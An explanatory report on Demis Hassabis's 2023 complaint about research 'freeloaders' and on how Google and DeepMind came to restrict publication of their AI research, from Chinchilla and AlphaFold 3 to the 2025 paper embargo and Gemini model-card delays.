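# Demis Hassabis's 2023 warning about research "freeloaders" and DeepMind's move toward publishing less

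## What Hassabis said in the TIME interview

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind. He led it, and the larger Google unit that grew out of it, until August 2026. He told Fortune that he and his partners started the company in 2010, and they sold it to Google in 2014 for about $500 million. DeepMind became known for AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and then for AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold.

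TIME published Billy Perrigo's profile of Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, on 12 January 2023 under the title *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*. In it, Hassabis complained of "freeloaders" who read published AI research and add none of their own. He also argued against "moving fast and breaking things". Over the next three years, Google and DeepMind tightened their rules on what their researchers may publish.

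### The custom of open publication

Through the 2010s, the big AI companies published much as universities do. Their researchers posted papers on new methods where anyone could read them for free, and often released the code too. Papers, code and data that any lab can use make up a research commons.

Its most famous item is the transformer, the network design on which modern language models run. It came from Google Brain and Google Research, Google's own AI groups, rather than from DeepMind, which stayed separate from them until April 2023. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) described it in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier translation programs worked through a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. In a transformer, every position in the text draws on all the others at once. The network computes a weight for how much each other word matters, then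 takes the weighted sum. Because the positions are handled together, training was easy to spread over many processors. The larger version reached a record score in English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips.

Vaswani and colleagues published the equations, the layer sizes and the formula for the learning rate, so a competent outsider could rebuild the transformer. OpenAI, DeepMind's rival, did so and went on to train GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). OpenAI also published a paper on GPT-3, so at that stage it was contributing to published research as well as using it.

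### The "freeloaders" passage

The remark comes well into the profile, in a paragraph about whether DeepMind is immune to competitive pressure. After describing one DeepMind paper and one unreleased chatbot, Perrigo writes that the company may soon have to change its calculus. Hassabis then says that "we have to start thinking about the freeloaders", meaning people "reading but not contributing to that information base", and adds that this "includes nation states as well". Perrigo could not get him to name any. "It's pretty obvious, who you might think," Hassabis said. Many readers will have thought of China, though he did not name it.

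Perrigo makes the strongest claim in the paragraph, that the industry's culture of open publishing may soon need to end, and presents it as something Hassabis "suggests". In the quotation itself, Hassabis says only that it is time to start thinking about a problem. It isn't clear whether his "we" means DeepMind or the whole field. "That information base" refers to something he had said just before, which TIME did not print.

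The claim that Hassabis called for an end to open publishing comes from Perrigo's paraphrase, which may be fair, since Perrigo heard the whole conversation. Hassabis did not announce a policy, and he mentioned no approval process, waiting period for papers or list of closed subjects. Google's rule on papers came later in 2023, and in January 2026 Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* listed a pullback in open research among the factors slowing the field.

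### Chinchilla, the paper DeepMind nearly held back

The same paragraph includes an example of the choice between publishing and withholding. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* how a lab with a fixed amount of computing power should balance the size of a model against the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with fixed computing power, a bigger model has to be trained on less text.

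In a 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, advised that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times bigger and its training text only 1.8 times longer. Labs accepted this advice, building huge models and training nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to check this, and they estimated in three ways how best to split computing power between model size and training text. First, they took the lowest error that any run reached at each level of computing power. Second, they fixed nine computing budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest error. Third, they fitted a formula in which error falls separately with model size (N) and the amount of text (D). All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that size and text should grow in equal proportion.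 Ten times the computing power then means about 3.2 times as much of each. The earlier mistake came partly from the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a network makes as it trains, which normally shrinks toward the end of a run. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for every model and taken some error readings before the rate had come down. Those readings were too high, which biased the result toward big models.

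To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla on the same computing budget as Gopher, DeepMind's existing large model.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Score on BIG-bench, a set of varied language tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

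Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it on nearly everything. Forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. It also took less computing power to run, because the computing power a model needs for each answer is proportional to its size. The finding is still used as a rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives as about 20 training tokens per parameter. The survey cautions that this ratio minimises training error for a given compute budget, and that developers now often go far past it on purpose to get a small model that needs little computing power to use.

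So DeepMind had a recipe for getting more out of the same machines. Hassabis told TIME that the company's internal ethics board discussed whether releasing it would be unethical. The worry, in Perrigo's paraphrase, was that less scrupulous firms could use it to put out more powerful systems without firm guardrails. This board, the Institutional Review Committee, drew its members from across the company under the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and passed disagreements up to the executives. (It was a different body from the independent ethics board that Google had reportedly promised when it bought DeepMind. Hassabis would not confirm that that one existed.)

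DeepMind published. One of the reasons, Hassabis said, was that "we weren't the only people to know". He gave no others.

This argument is decent but incomplete. Withholding a finding protects nobody if everyone who might misuse it already has it, but the people who already knew may not have been the people the board was worried about. Two or three careful labs could have worked out the Chinchilla result privately, and everyone else would still have learned it from the paper. Hassabis did not say who already knew. Hoffmann and colleagues called their methods "easy to reproduce", which is a virtue in a scientific paper but was also what made this one a hazard. In their closing discussion, they raised different dangers: toxic language, bias and private information in increasingly large datasets.

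Chinchilla is also a poor example of freeloading. DeepMind's researchers had read a rival's published work, found an error and published the correction. Two years later, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) in turn partly reconstructed their data and challenged the confidence intervals they had reported. In both cases the readers contributed research of their own, while the board's concern had been with what reckless readers might build.

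### "Moving fast and breaking things"

Earlier in the profile, Hassabis urged caution, though more about products than papers. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said. "Move fast and break things" was Facebook's motto. Zuckerberg (2012) explained it in *Facebook IPO*, his letter to investors as the company prepared to sell shares. Under one of five core values, he wrote that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly. He retired the motto two years later, telling developers that fixing bugs had been slowing Facebook down. The news agency AP recorded the replacement as "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure).

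In *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, a Facebook executive describes the slogan "move fast and break things" as a warning against getting comfortable and a readiness to risk a good product for a great one. Perrigo gives its popular meaning, release first and repair later, and links it to the disinformation, hate speech and incitement to genocide that later appeared on Facebook. Hassabis was clearly using the popular meaning. He had also held his view for a long time. Alan Eustace, the Google executive who scouted DeepMind before Google bought it, told TIME that Hassabis had wanted to understand the consequences of the technology before anyone invented it.

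Hassabis compared some people in the field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". He was accusing them of ignorance, a charge that fits careless developers better than freeloaders, who presumably know what they are reading and why.

Publishing a paper and releasing a product are separate decisions, as DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow shows. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which Hassabis co-authored, describes how Sparrow was built. The researchers started from Chinchilla and wrote 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. Paid participants chose between answers or tried to trick the chatbot into breaking a particular rule, and the researchers trained it further on those judgements. Sparrow could also search Google and show its evidence. Participants judged its answers to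 factual questions plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time, and they got it to break a rule in 8% of attempts. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the model broke the rules about three times as often before this training.

All of this was public by September 2022, but DeepMind had not deployed the chatbot itself. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at the lab, told VentureBeat that this was because Sparrow had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types".

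By the time of the profile, DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a test with a limited group of users, some time in 2023. Perrigo attributes the delay to DeepMind's work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources, and quotes Hassabis as saying, "It's right to be cautious on that front." Sparrow had already been citing sources since September, so the remaining work was presumably to make it cite them more reliably.

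### When the interview took place

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) wrote that Hassabis made the remarks about moving fast and about dangerous material when they last spoke, in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Readers of the profile in January 2023 may have taken it as DeepMind's answer to the chatbot, which had become a sensation the month before, but the dates don't support that reading.

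The profile, however, discusses ChatGPT's success in December, so Perrigo must have written part of it after the interview. He does not date each remark, and his 2025 article does not repeat the line about freeloaders, so that line has no date of its own. It most likely comes from the same interview, since the profile mentions only one "rare interview". But reporters do go back with further questions, and the comparison of Sparrow with ChatGPT a few lines earlier might come from a later exchange, or might equally be Perrigo's own addition.

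The calls for caution came before ChatGPT, and the complaint about freeloaders probably did too, so the quotation is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed Hassabis's mind about publishing. DeepMind did already have competition, though. GPT-3 had been out since 2020, and OpenAI was already more willing than DeepMind to let the public use its tools.

### Three reasons to publish less

A lab might withhold research because the findings could be dangerous if misused, because it wants to keep a commercial lead, or because others read its work and share nothing in return. These motives are easy to confuse, but they lead to different rules about what to publish.

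A lab that fears misuse decides what to publish by content. It withholds dangerous results, even if it otherwise publishes generously, and can release harmless ones to everyone, including freeloaders. A company protecting its lead decides by value to competitors, so it will withhold even a safe technique for saving computing power. A complaint about reciprocity is about who reads the papers, and it is awkward to act on because a lab can't publish to only some of the public. The lab can trade results privately with those who contribute, or it can publish less to everyone. The complaint would no longer apply if the freeloaders began to share.

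Of the reasons for publishing less, misuse has the most support in the interview. It was the issue in the Chinchilla debate and the reason for the comparison with dangerous material. Only the freeloaders remark supports reciprocity, but that remark is in Hassabis's own words. The mention of "nation states" could fit either reason, since a government that reads others' research but publishes none is a freeloader and may also be dangerous. In the 2025 interview, Hassabis talked to Perrigo about misuse, and how to keep powerful AI from bad actors, including "rogue nations", while leaving it open to good ones.

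The profile includes nothing from Hassabis about a commercial motive. Perrigo brings up competitive pressure and gives Chinchilla as his example, which is an odd choice, since a company guarding its lead would have kept that paper to itself. An executive's silence on the point proves little either way. A company that had decided to protect its lead could make the same complaint about freeloaders, and its motive would become clear only later, from whether it kept sharing with the labs that do contribute.

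## First reactions and Google's new rule on papers in 2023

Most people who discussed the TIME profile online in January 2023 were already worried about AI, and they were interested in Hassabis's advice about speed. On forums about AI risk, they reposted his lines on moving fast and on experimentalists holding dangerous material. One reader also copied the "freeloaders" passage under its own heading, but the comments below were about other things. One commenter thought that executives give interviews mainly because it is an easy way to calm the public.

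Hassabis's advice looked different when compared with Google's plans. Soon after the profile came out, The New York Times reported that, according to an internal presentation, Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take in releasing AI. Through a fast track called the "Green Lane", Google would push the employees who review products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful.

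One forum user compared this report with Hassabis's call for caution and concluded that Google was speeding up a technology that its own subsidiary considered dangerous. Some people who replied blamed Google for the race because it was defending its search business, while others doubted that any company in its position would hold back. Another was amazed that anyone trusted AI executives, given how much they gain by making their products sound powerful. That suspicion is reasonable when applied to Hassabis's general warning, but his complaint about freeloaders doesn't promote a product.

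TIME had itself published criticism from Paris Marx, host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. In response to Hassabis's hope that advanced AI would bring "radical abundance" and a more equal economy, Marx argued that corporations such as DeepMind's owner have to maximise value for shareholders and have no interest in redistributing wealth. Marx did not discuss publishing, but the argument also applies there, because a company with that duty has a reason to keep valuable research to itself, whatever its scientists think about freeloaders.

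### The launch of Bard

On 6 February 2023, less than four weeks after the profile, Google announced Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, called it an "experimental conversational A.I. service", as Fortune (2023) reported. Bard ran on Google's language model LaMDA and would go first to a group of "trusted testers".

The Swiss newspaper NZZ published an interview with Hassabis the same day, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023). Fulterer had met him in Davos and asked when the public could try a competitor to ChatGPT. Hassabis couldn't say yet. He said that chatbots still gave false answers, which matters little for entertainment but a great deal for medical advice, and that nobody can fully test a system that learns. He said a beta version might come first and hoped it would be ready soon.

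The Bard announcement alone doesn't show that Google ignored Hassabis's advice. Bard was Google's product, not DeepMind's, and a trial with selected testers is roughly what Hassabis had in mind for Sparrow. Staff accounts are better evidence of haste. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, wrote in April that the rush to release products had demoralised some workers, who said Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms in order to catch up.

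In March, Hassabis defended Google for holding back its chatbots before ChatGPT. Some people suspected that the company was afraid of damaging its own search engine, but he denied this in Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, saying the delay was "about being responsible". He repeated the advice he had given TIME, that developers should put safeguards in place before a release "rather than just fixing them after the fact". But he also made a concession that does not appear in the TIME profile: "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics."

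### Products first, papers later

In early May, The Washington Post reported that Google had changed its policy on research papers earlier in the year. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which summarised the story, said Google's researchers would release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products. Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements*, a short Swedish news item, credits the rule to Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research. The Post relied on people familiar with the meeting where staff heard about the change, so the public knows about the rule only second-hand.

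The two summaries differ slightly on how strict the rule was. According to Feber, Google would launch a product before publishing the science behind it. In the Fox Business version, product teams get the first chance to use a finding, and a paper could presumably go out if they had no use for it. The difference matters for research with no obvious commercial use. Under the stricter version, a Google Brain team that worked on machine learning for smell might have waited a very long time to publish anything.

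Fox Business attributed the new rule partly to concern that Google Research's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. The concern had some basis, since the "T" in GPT stands for the transformer, which Google developed. Google Research had published several hundred more AI studies since 2019. Along with the rule, Google introduced evaluation metrics meant to turn research into products more quickly.

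Google was worried that OpenAI, a competitor, had used published research to get ahead. This resembles Hassabis's complaint about others profiting from published work, but OpenAI was not a freeloader in his sense, because it also published research. Fox Business counted 161 research papers on OpenAI's website, going back to 2016.

The rule was also badly designed for stopping freeloaders. It delayed papers for everyone, including university groups that publish all their work, and later made them available even to governments that publish nothing. It also would not have done much to prevent misuse, because a dangerous finding could be published as soon as it was in a product. The rule did protect Google's head start, so of the three possible reasons for publishing less, it best fits the commercial one, which the Post's sources also gave.

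Dean's authority covered Google Research, which then included Google Brain. DeepMind was still separate, so the rule did not apply to it. None of the reporting links the rule to Hassabis's remark. The timing also makes a link less likely, because he probably spoke about freeloaders before ChatGPT came out, and Google introduced the rule in response to ChatGPT's success.

### Why Google had given its research away

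Brian Kihoon Lee had already worked out why the old policy would end when he wrote *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) in December 2022, while he was a researcher at Google Brain. He posted it the following April, after Google had laid him off. He wanted to explain why a company would spend vast sums on open-ended research and then publish the results for free.

Lee gives three reasons. First, publishing brought prestige, which helped with hiring. Second, researchers could quit and take their knowledge with them anyway, so secrecy protected less than it seemed to. Third, a good paper could push a whole field in a direction that suited Google, which Lee calls the "catalyst theory". Google wanted computers to handle language better, so it published key work in 2014 and again, with the transformer, in 2017, and other people's research followed. Few other companies had both the computing power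 and the customers to offer the resulting technology to a billion users, so Google could expect to gain from progress made anywhere.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on the competition, which Lee divides into peacetime and wartime. In peacetime, a company should spend money on growing the whole pie as long as its own slice grows by more than it spends. In wartime, it also has to watch how much its competitors' slices grow. In an invented example, a piece of research costs Google $1 million and eventually earns it $3 million, while the published paper earns Microsoft $10 million. Google would publish in peacetime because it ends up $2 million better off, but in wartime it may keep the paper back because publishing leaves it further behind Microsoft.

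Lee thought OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft had brought on the war by creating a second giant able to deploy AI on Google's scale. He judged the catalyst theory "almost certainly dead at Google". His essay does not mention Dean's rule, but the rule is roughly what one would expect from its argument.

Lee's peacetime case also weakens the complaint about freeloaders. Under the catalyst theory, a reader who contributes nothing does Google no harm, and may even help it by becoming a customer or training people Google later hires. Only readers who can compete with Google are a problem, and they are just as much of a problem if they publish their own research.

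He was less sure that publishing papers had lost Google its lead. An early lead in research is only as valuable as the products that come out of it, and many people at Brain thought Google was failing to use its discoveries. Some had left because of it. Hassabis later said something similar about ChatGPT. According to him, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (a lab founded by former OpenAI employees) all had language models of roughly the same ability, and were surprised by how much the public wanted one. If so, holding back papers in 2022 would not have protected Google from ChatGPT, though holding back the transformer in 2017 might have. But Google would then have lost five years of other people's improvements to the transformer.

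### OpenAI's reasons for secrecy

OpenAI became more secretive at almost the same time. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 with a 98-page technical report that omitted the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. The report gave "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, then told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he said, a quote that Fortune repeated in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023). He argued that if AI is going to become extremely powerful, releasing it for anyone to use and modify is a bad idea, because at some point it will be easy to do great harm with it.

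But Sutskever put competition first when he explained why OpenAI was now keeping GPT-4's details secret. He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He also told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. Safety would become a reason later, he said, as the models grew more capable. So people who quote "we were wrong" to explain GPT-4's secrecy are citing the reason Sutskever ranked second.

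Secrecy also creates safety risks. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the company Nomic AI, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* that people who can't see the data a model was trained on can't easily tell where it will fail. He compared using such a model to trusting a self-driving car with no experience of snow. Sutskever saw "merit" in the related argument that more people studying a model would learn more about it, and said OpenAI gave some research institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not think individual companies should be making the decision.

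OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4 also made Hassabis's word "freeloaders" a little more apt. OpenAI could still read everything Google and DeepMind published, but they could learn almost nothing about how OpenAI had built its best model.

### The merger of April 2023

On 20 April 2023, Pichai moved the Brain team out of Google Research and merged it with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Dean became chief scientist to both Google DeepMind and Google Research, reporting to Pichai. Google called this an "elevated role", but two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that he was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. James Manyika, another senior executive, took over the rest of Google Research.

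Hassabis had previously been responsible only for DeepMind's papers. Now he also ran the Brain group, which had helped invent the transformer and whose researchers had recently become subject to Dean's rule on papers. Neither he nor Pichai mentioned publication in their notes to staff, so it isn't clear whether the rule still applied to the Brain researchers. Hassabis was in charge when Google DeepMind later put some of its papers under a six-month embargo.

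In his note to staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published on the day of the merger, Hassabis wrote that "we need to work with greater speed" and simplify how they made decisions. This was awkward because he had advised against moving fast in print three months earlier. He did not contradict himself outright, since he was writing about research and engineering and promised twice that the work would be safe and responsible. But he had urged his competitors to slow down, and a faster Google DeepMind gave them less reason to.

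### What Hassabis said about publishing

Hassabis told Axios in March 2023 that "it's not the case that open sourcing is a panacea", though DeepMind had open-sourced a version of AlphaFold, which he saw as a key way to speed up science.

He went further in July in a Verge podcast episode, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, when Patel (2023) asked him about a leaked memo. In it, a Google engineer had argued that Google had "no moat", meaning no lasting protection against competitors, because free open-source models were catching up. Hassabis said that the memo was real but that he disagreed with it. He said DeepMind had done "tons" of open-source work and publishing, and that open research was a key part of scientific discussion. He then listed the considerations on the other side: "Obviously commercial ones, but also safety questions".

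His safety worry was about people who lack the skill to build a powerful system but could adapt one for malicious purposes if they got hold of it. He admitted this had been "quite theoretical" so far but expected it to become very important. This worry is a better argument against releasing a finished model than against publishing a paper, since someone who can't build a system gets little from a description of how to build one.

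The word "commercial" was new. Six months after the TIME profile, he mentioned a business reason as if it were obvious, and he did not bring up freeloaders in that answer.

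## Tighter limits at Google DeepMind in 2024 and 2025

In 2023 Hassabis could still cite AlphaFold as an example of DeepMind sharing its best work. A year later the lab released the next version, AlphaFold 3, on much tighter terms, and one of its executives gave a commercial reason.

### AlphaFold 3

DeepMind had been generous with the earlier release, AlphaFold 2, publishing both the paper and its source code in July 2021. A week later, in *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*, Hassabis announced a free database of more than 350,000 predicted protein structures. Scientists elsewhere adapted the code to design new proteins and to predict how proteins fit together.

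AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as DNA and ligands, small molecules that include many drugs. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) reports an improvement of at least 50% over existing methods for these interactions. The AlphaFold 3 paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. Most of its authors worked at DeepMind or at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, and Hassabis ran both.

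The paper described the method in pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that a computer can't run. DeepMind withheld the code and the weights, which are the trained model's parameters. Instead, it gave scientists a free web server for non-commercial use only. At first the server allowed ten predictions a day, and it accepted only a fixed list of ligands, so outsiders could not try the model on a newly designed drug molecule.

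Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in an open letter to Nature dated 14 May, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that nobody could properly check the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims. One of the letter's ten writers, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, he had no chance to review the revised version before publication. The scientists expected turning the pseudocode into a working program to take months. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought DeepMind had disclosed only as much as a company announcement would while enjoying the prestige of a peer-reviewed paper.

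Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers factors including biosecurity. But biosecurity doesn't explain DeepMind's choice very well. John Jumper, the lead author on AlphaFold 2, reportedly said that DeepMind and Isomorphic had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the small added risk. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, gave another reason in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), saying that DeepMind wanted scientists to have access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

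Kohli gave a commercial motive, which Hassabis had not done in the TIME profile. Freeloading is a poor explanation for the limits, because they frustrated academic biologists who publish their own work. AlphaFold 3 also depends on other people's openness. The documentation for its code lists several public databases that it uses, including the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of structures determined by experiment.

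Nature made a fair case for the partial release in an editorial, arguing that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should work with companies to get more of it published. One reader of Retraction Watch also preferred a paper with restrictions to no paper. But Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University whose group set out to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode, complained to GEN of a double standard, since Nature expects academics to provide their code.

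After more than 500 people had signed the letter, some of the paper's authors promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and DeepMind did so on 11 November 2024. *Addendum*, a short note in Nature (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), linked to the inference code, which runs the trained model. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3* called the release a surprise, although DeepMind had promised it in May.

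The phrase "open sources" was also too generous, because open-source licences normally allow commercial use. Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* notes that the code was released under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0). Researchers who wanted the weights had to apply through Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form, and Google granted access at its "sole discretion".

| | AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, November 2024 |
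|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Open source | Withheld, with pseudocode in its place | Public, for non-commercial use |
| Weights | Downloadable | Withheld | On request, for non-commercial use |

By June 2026 Google DeepMind had moved the code to the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. It still gave out the weights only on request, and the code is of little use to a drug company without them.

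### The rules reported in April 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former scientists at the lab. Some papers now had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals before publishing, according to the summary in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Márquez writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI. It isn't clear how DeepMind decided what was strategic. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the embargo lasted up to six months, and DeepMind blocked some papers altogether.

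DeepMind held papers back to avoid embarrassment as well as to avoid helping competitors. Three former scientists said it was reluctant to publish studies that made Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, look weaker than rivals such as GPT-4. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily reported that DeepMind did not want to appear "hostile".

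Withholding research to protect a reputation may harm readers more than withholding it to prevent misuse, keep a commercial lead or punish freeloaders. Other researchers lose time when a lab delays a useful technique, but they get a false picture when the lab publishes only the comparisons in which Gemini did better.

The embargo is easier to defend because Google gets six months to use a finding first, and then everyone can read it. Dean's 2023 rule, as the press described it, had no fixed end. An embargo would also keep a freeloader six months behind, though it does the same to every university. Chinchilla would almost certainly have counted as strategic in 2025, since it showed every lab how to get a better model from the same computing power. One current researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper for general use now.

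DeepMind did not deny that its policy had changed. It said it still shared a lot of research and was balancing this against strategic and competitive interests. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, a post on a personal blog, DeepMind also argued that the process helps researchers by making things clear to them early on. That would help someone about to spend months on a paper that DeepMind was never going to approve, but a blog post is weak evidence that DeepMind made the argument.

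The details of the rules come from people the Financial Times did not name, and no written policy has become public. The claim that DeepMind tightened its limits is still fairly well supported, because seven people spoke to the newspaper and DeepMind acknowledged a change. The claim about protecting Gemini's image is weaker because it comes largely from former employees, who may have left unhappy, and the press summaries don't identify any of the papers involved.

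Staff contracts may be part of the reason for the anonymity. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind's London employees over legally binding limits on what they may say. Some contracts set lifelong limits on criticising the company. According to Google, new hires now get different contracts and people who have left are not held to the limits, but researchers want the old contracts changed too.

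### Critics and defenders

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian startup building an AI science tool, said the rules marked "the end of an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She urged smaller European research groups to set themselves apart from the big American companies by collaborating.

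Her company presumably gains from open research, which is a reason to discount her alarm a little, but also means she knows what open papers are worth. AlphaFold doesn't quite fit her argument, because the reported embargo was about generative AI products such as Gemini, and DeepMind had already restricted AlphaFold 3 a year earlier for the sake of a drug company. But her broader point holds, since in both cases DeepMind became less open once it had a business to protect.

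Some of DeepMind's researchers were unhappy too. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is a career killer, and for some it was a direct reason to leave. One would expect this from Brian Kihoon Lee's account of Google Brain, in which publishing helped with hiring.

The best defence of the change came before the rules became public. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a startup, told Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, that the lab was no longer just an academic setting, "and rightfully so, in my view". He said he would have been more worried if DeepMind were still focused on open-ended research. He was talking about the shift toward products, which a company can make without hiding its results. Still, a lab that earns its money from products has more to lose by publishing than one that exists to do research.

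### Did DeepMind publish less?

According to figures from the search startup Zeta Alpha, reported by Smith, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, before the merger. Only Meta and Google, which Zeta Alpha counted separately from DeepMind, had more impact.

That figure is a useful baseline, but it would be hard to compare with a later one. The April 2023 merger added the Brain group's papers to DeepMind's, so the combined lab's share could rise even if every researcher published less. The share would fall if Chinese labs or universities produced more highly cited work. Papers also take time to gather citations, so the effect of an embargo reported in 2025 might not show up for years.

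Even a perfect count would leave out the papers that DeepMind finished but withheld. Suppose a lab finishes and publishes 100 papers one year. The next year it finishes 110 but withholds the five that would help its competitors most. Its count rises to 105 although it has become more secretive. To measure secrecy properly, an outsider would need to know which papers were finished, when each was ready and why any were delayed, and only DeepMind has that information.

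DeepMind continued to share some valuable work. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* report more than 241 million predicted structures in a release that matched its data to a 2025 protein catalogue, up from about 215 million in an earlier version. The database has remained public, though DeepMind reportedly disbanded the AlphaFold team in July 2026. In late 2025 Google DeepMind was also offering Gemma, a family of small open models that outsiders can download and run.

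These examples are data and models, not papers, so they don't show whether DeepMind published fewer papers. But "publishing less" is too broad a description of its behaviour, because DeepMind still shared protein structures and small models freely. The reported restrictions were strictest for research that could help a competitor to Gemini. This pattern fits a commercial motive rather than a policy aimed at freeloaders, since anyone can use the database and Gemma without giving anything back.

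### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, about a week before the Financial Times story, and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised this kind of report several times. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish one for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Each report would cover safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Google accepted a similar code of conduct from the G7 countries that October and made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

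On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no model card. About three weeks after the launch, Google published a six-page card, which one expert on AI governance called "meager". A longer report followed in late June.

In August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that the signatories also objected to the lack of detail about outside testing. They asked Google to publish safety reports on a set timetable, name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, and count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it.

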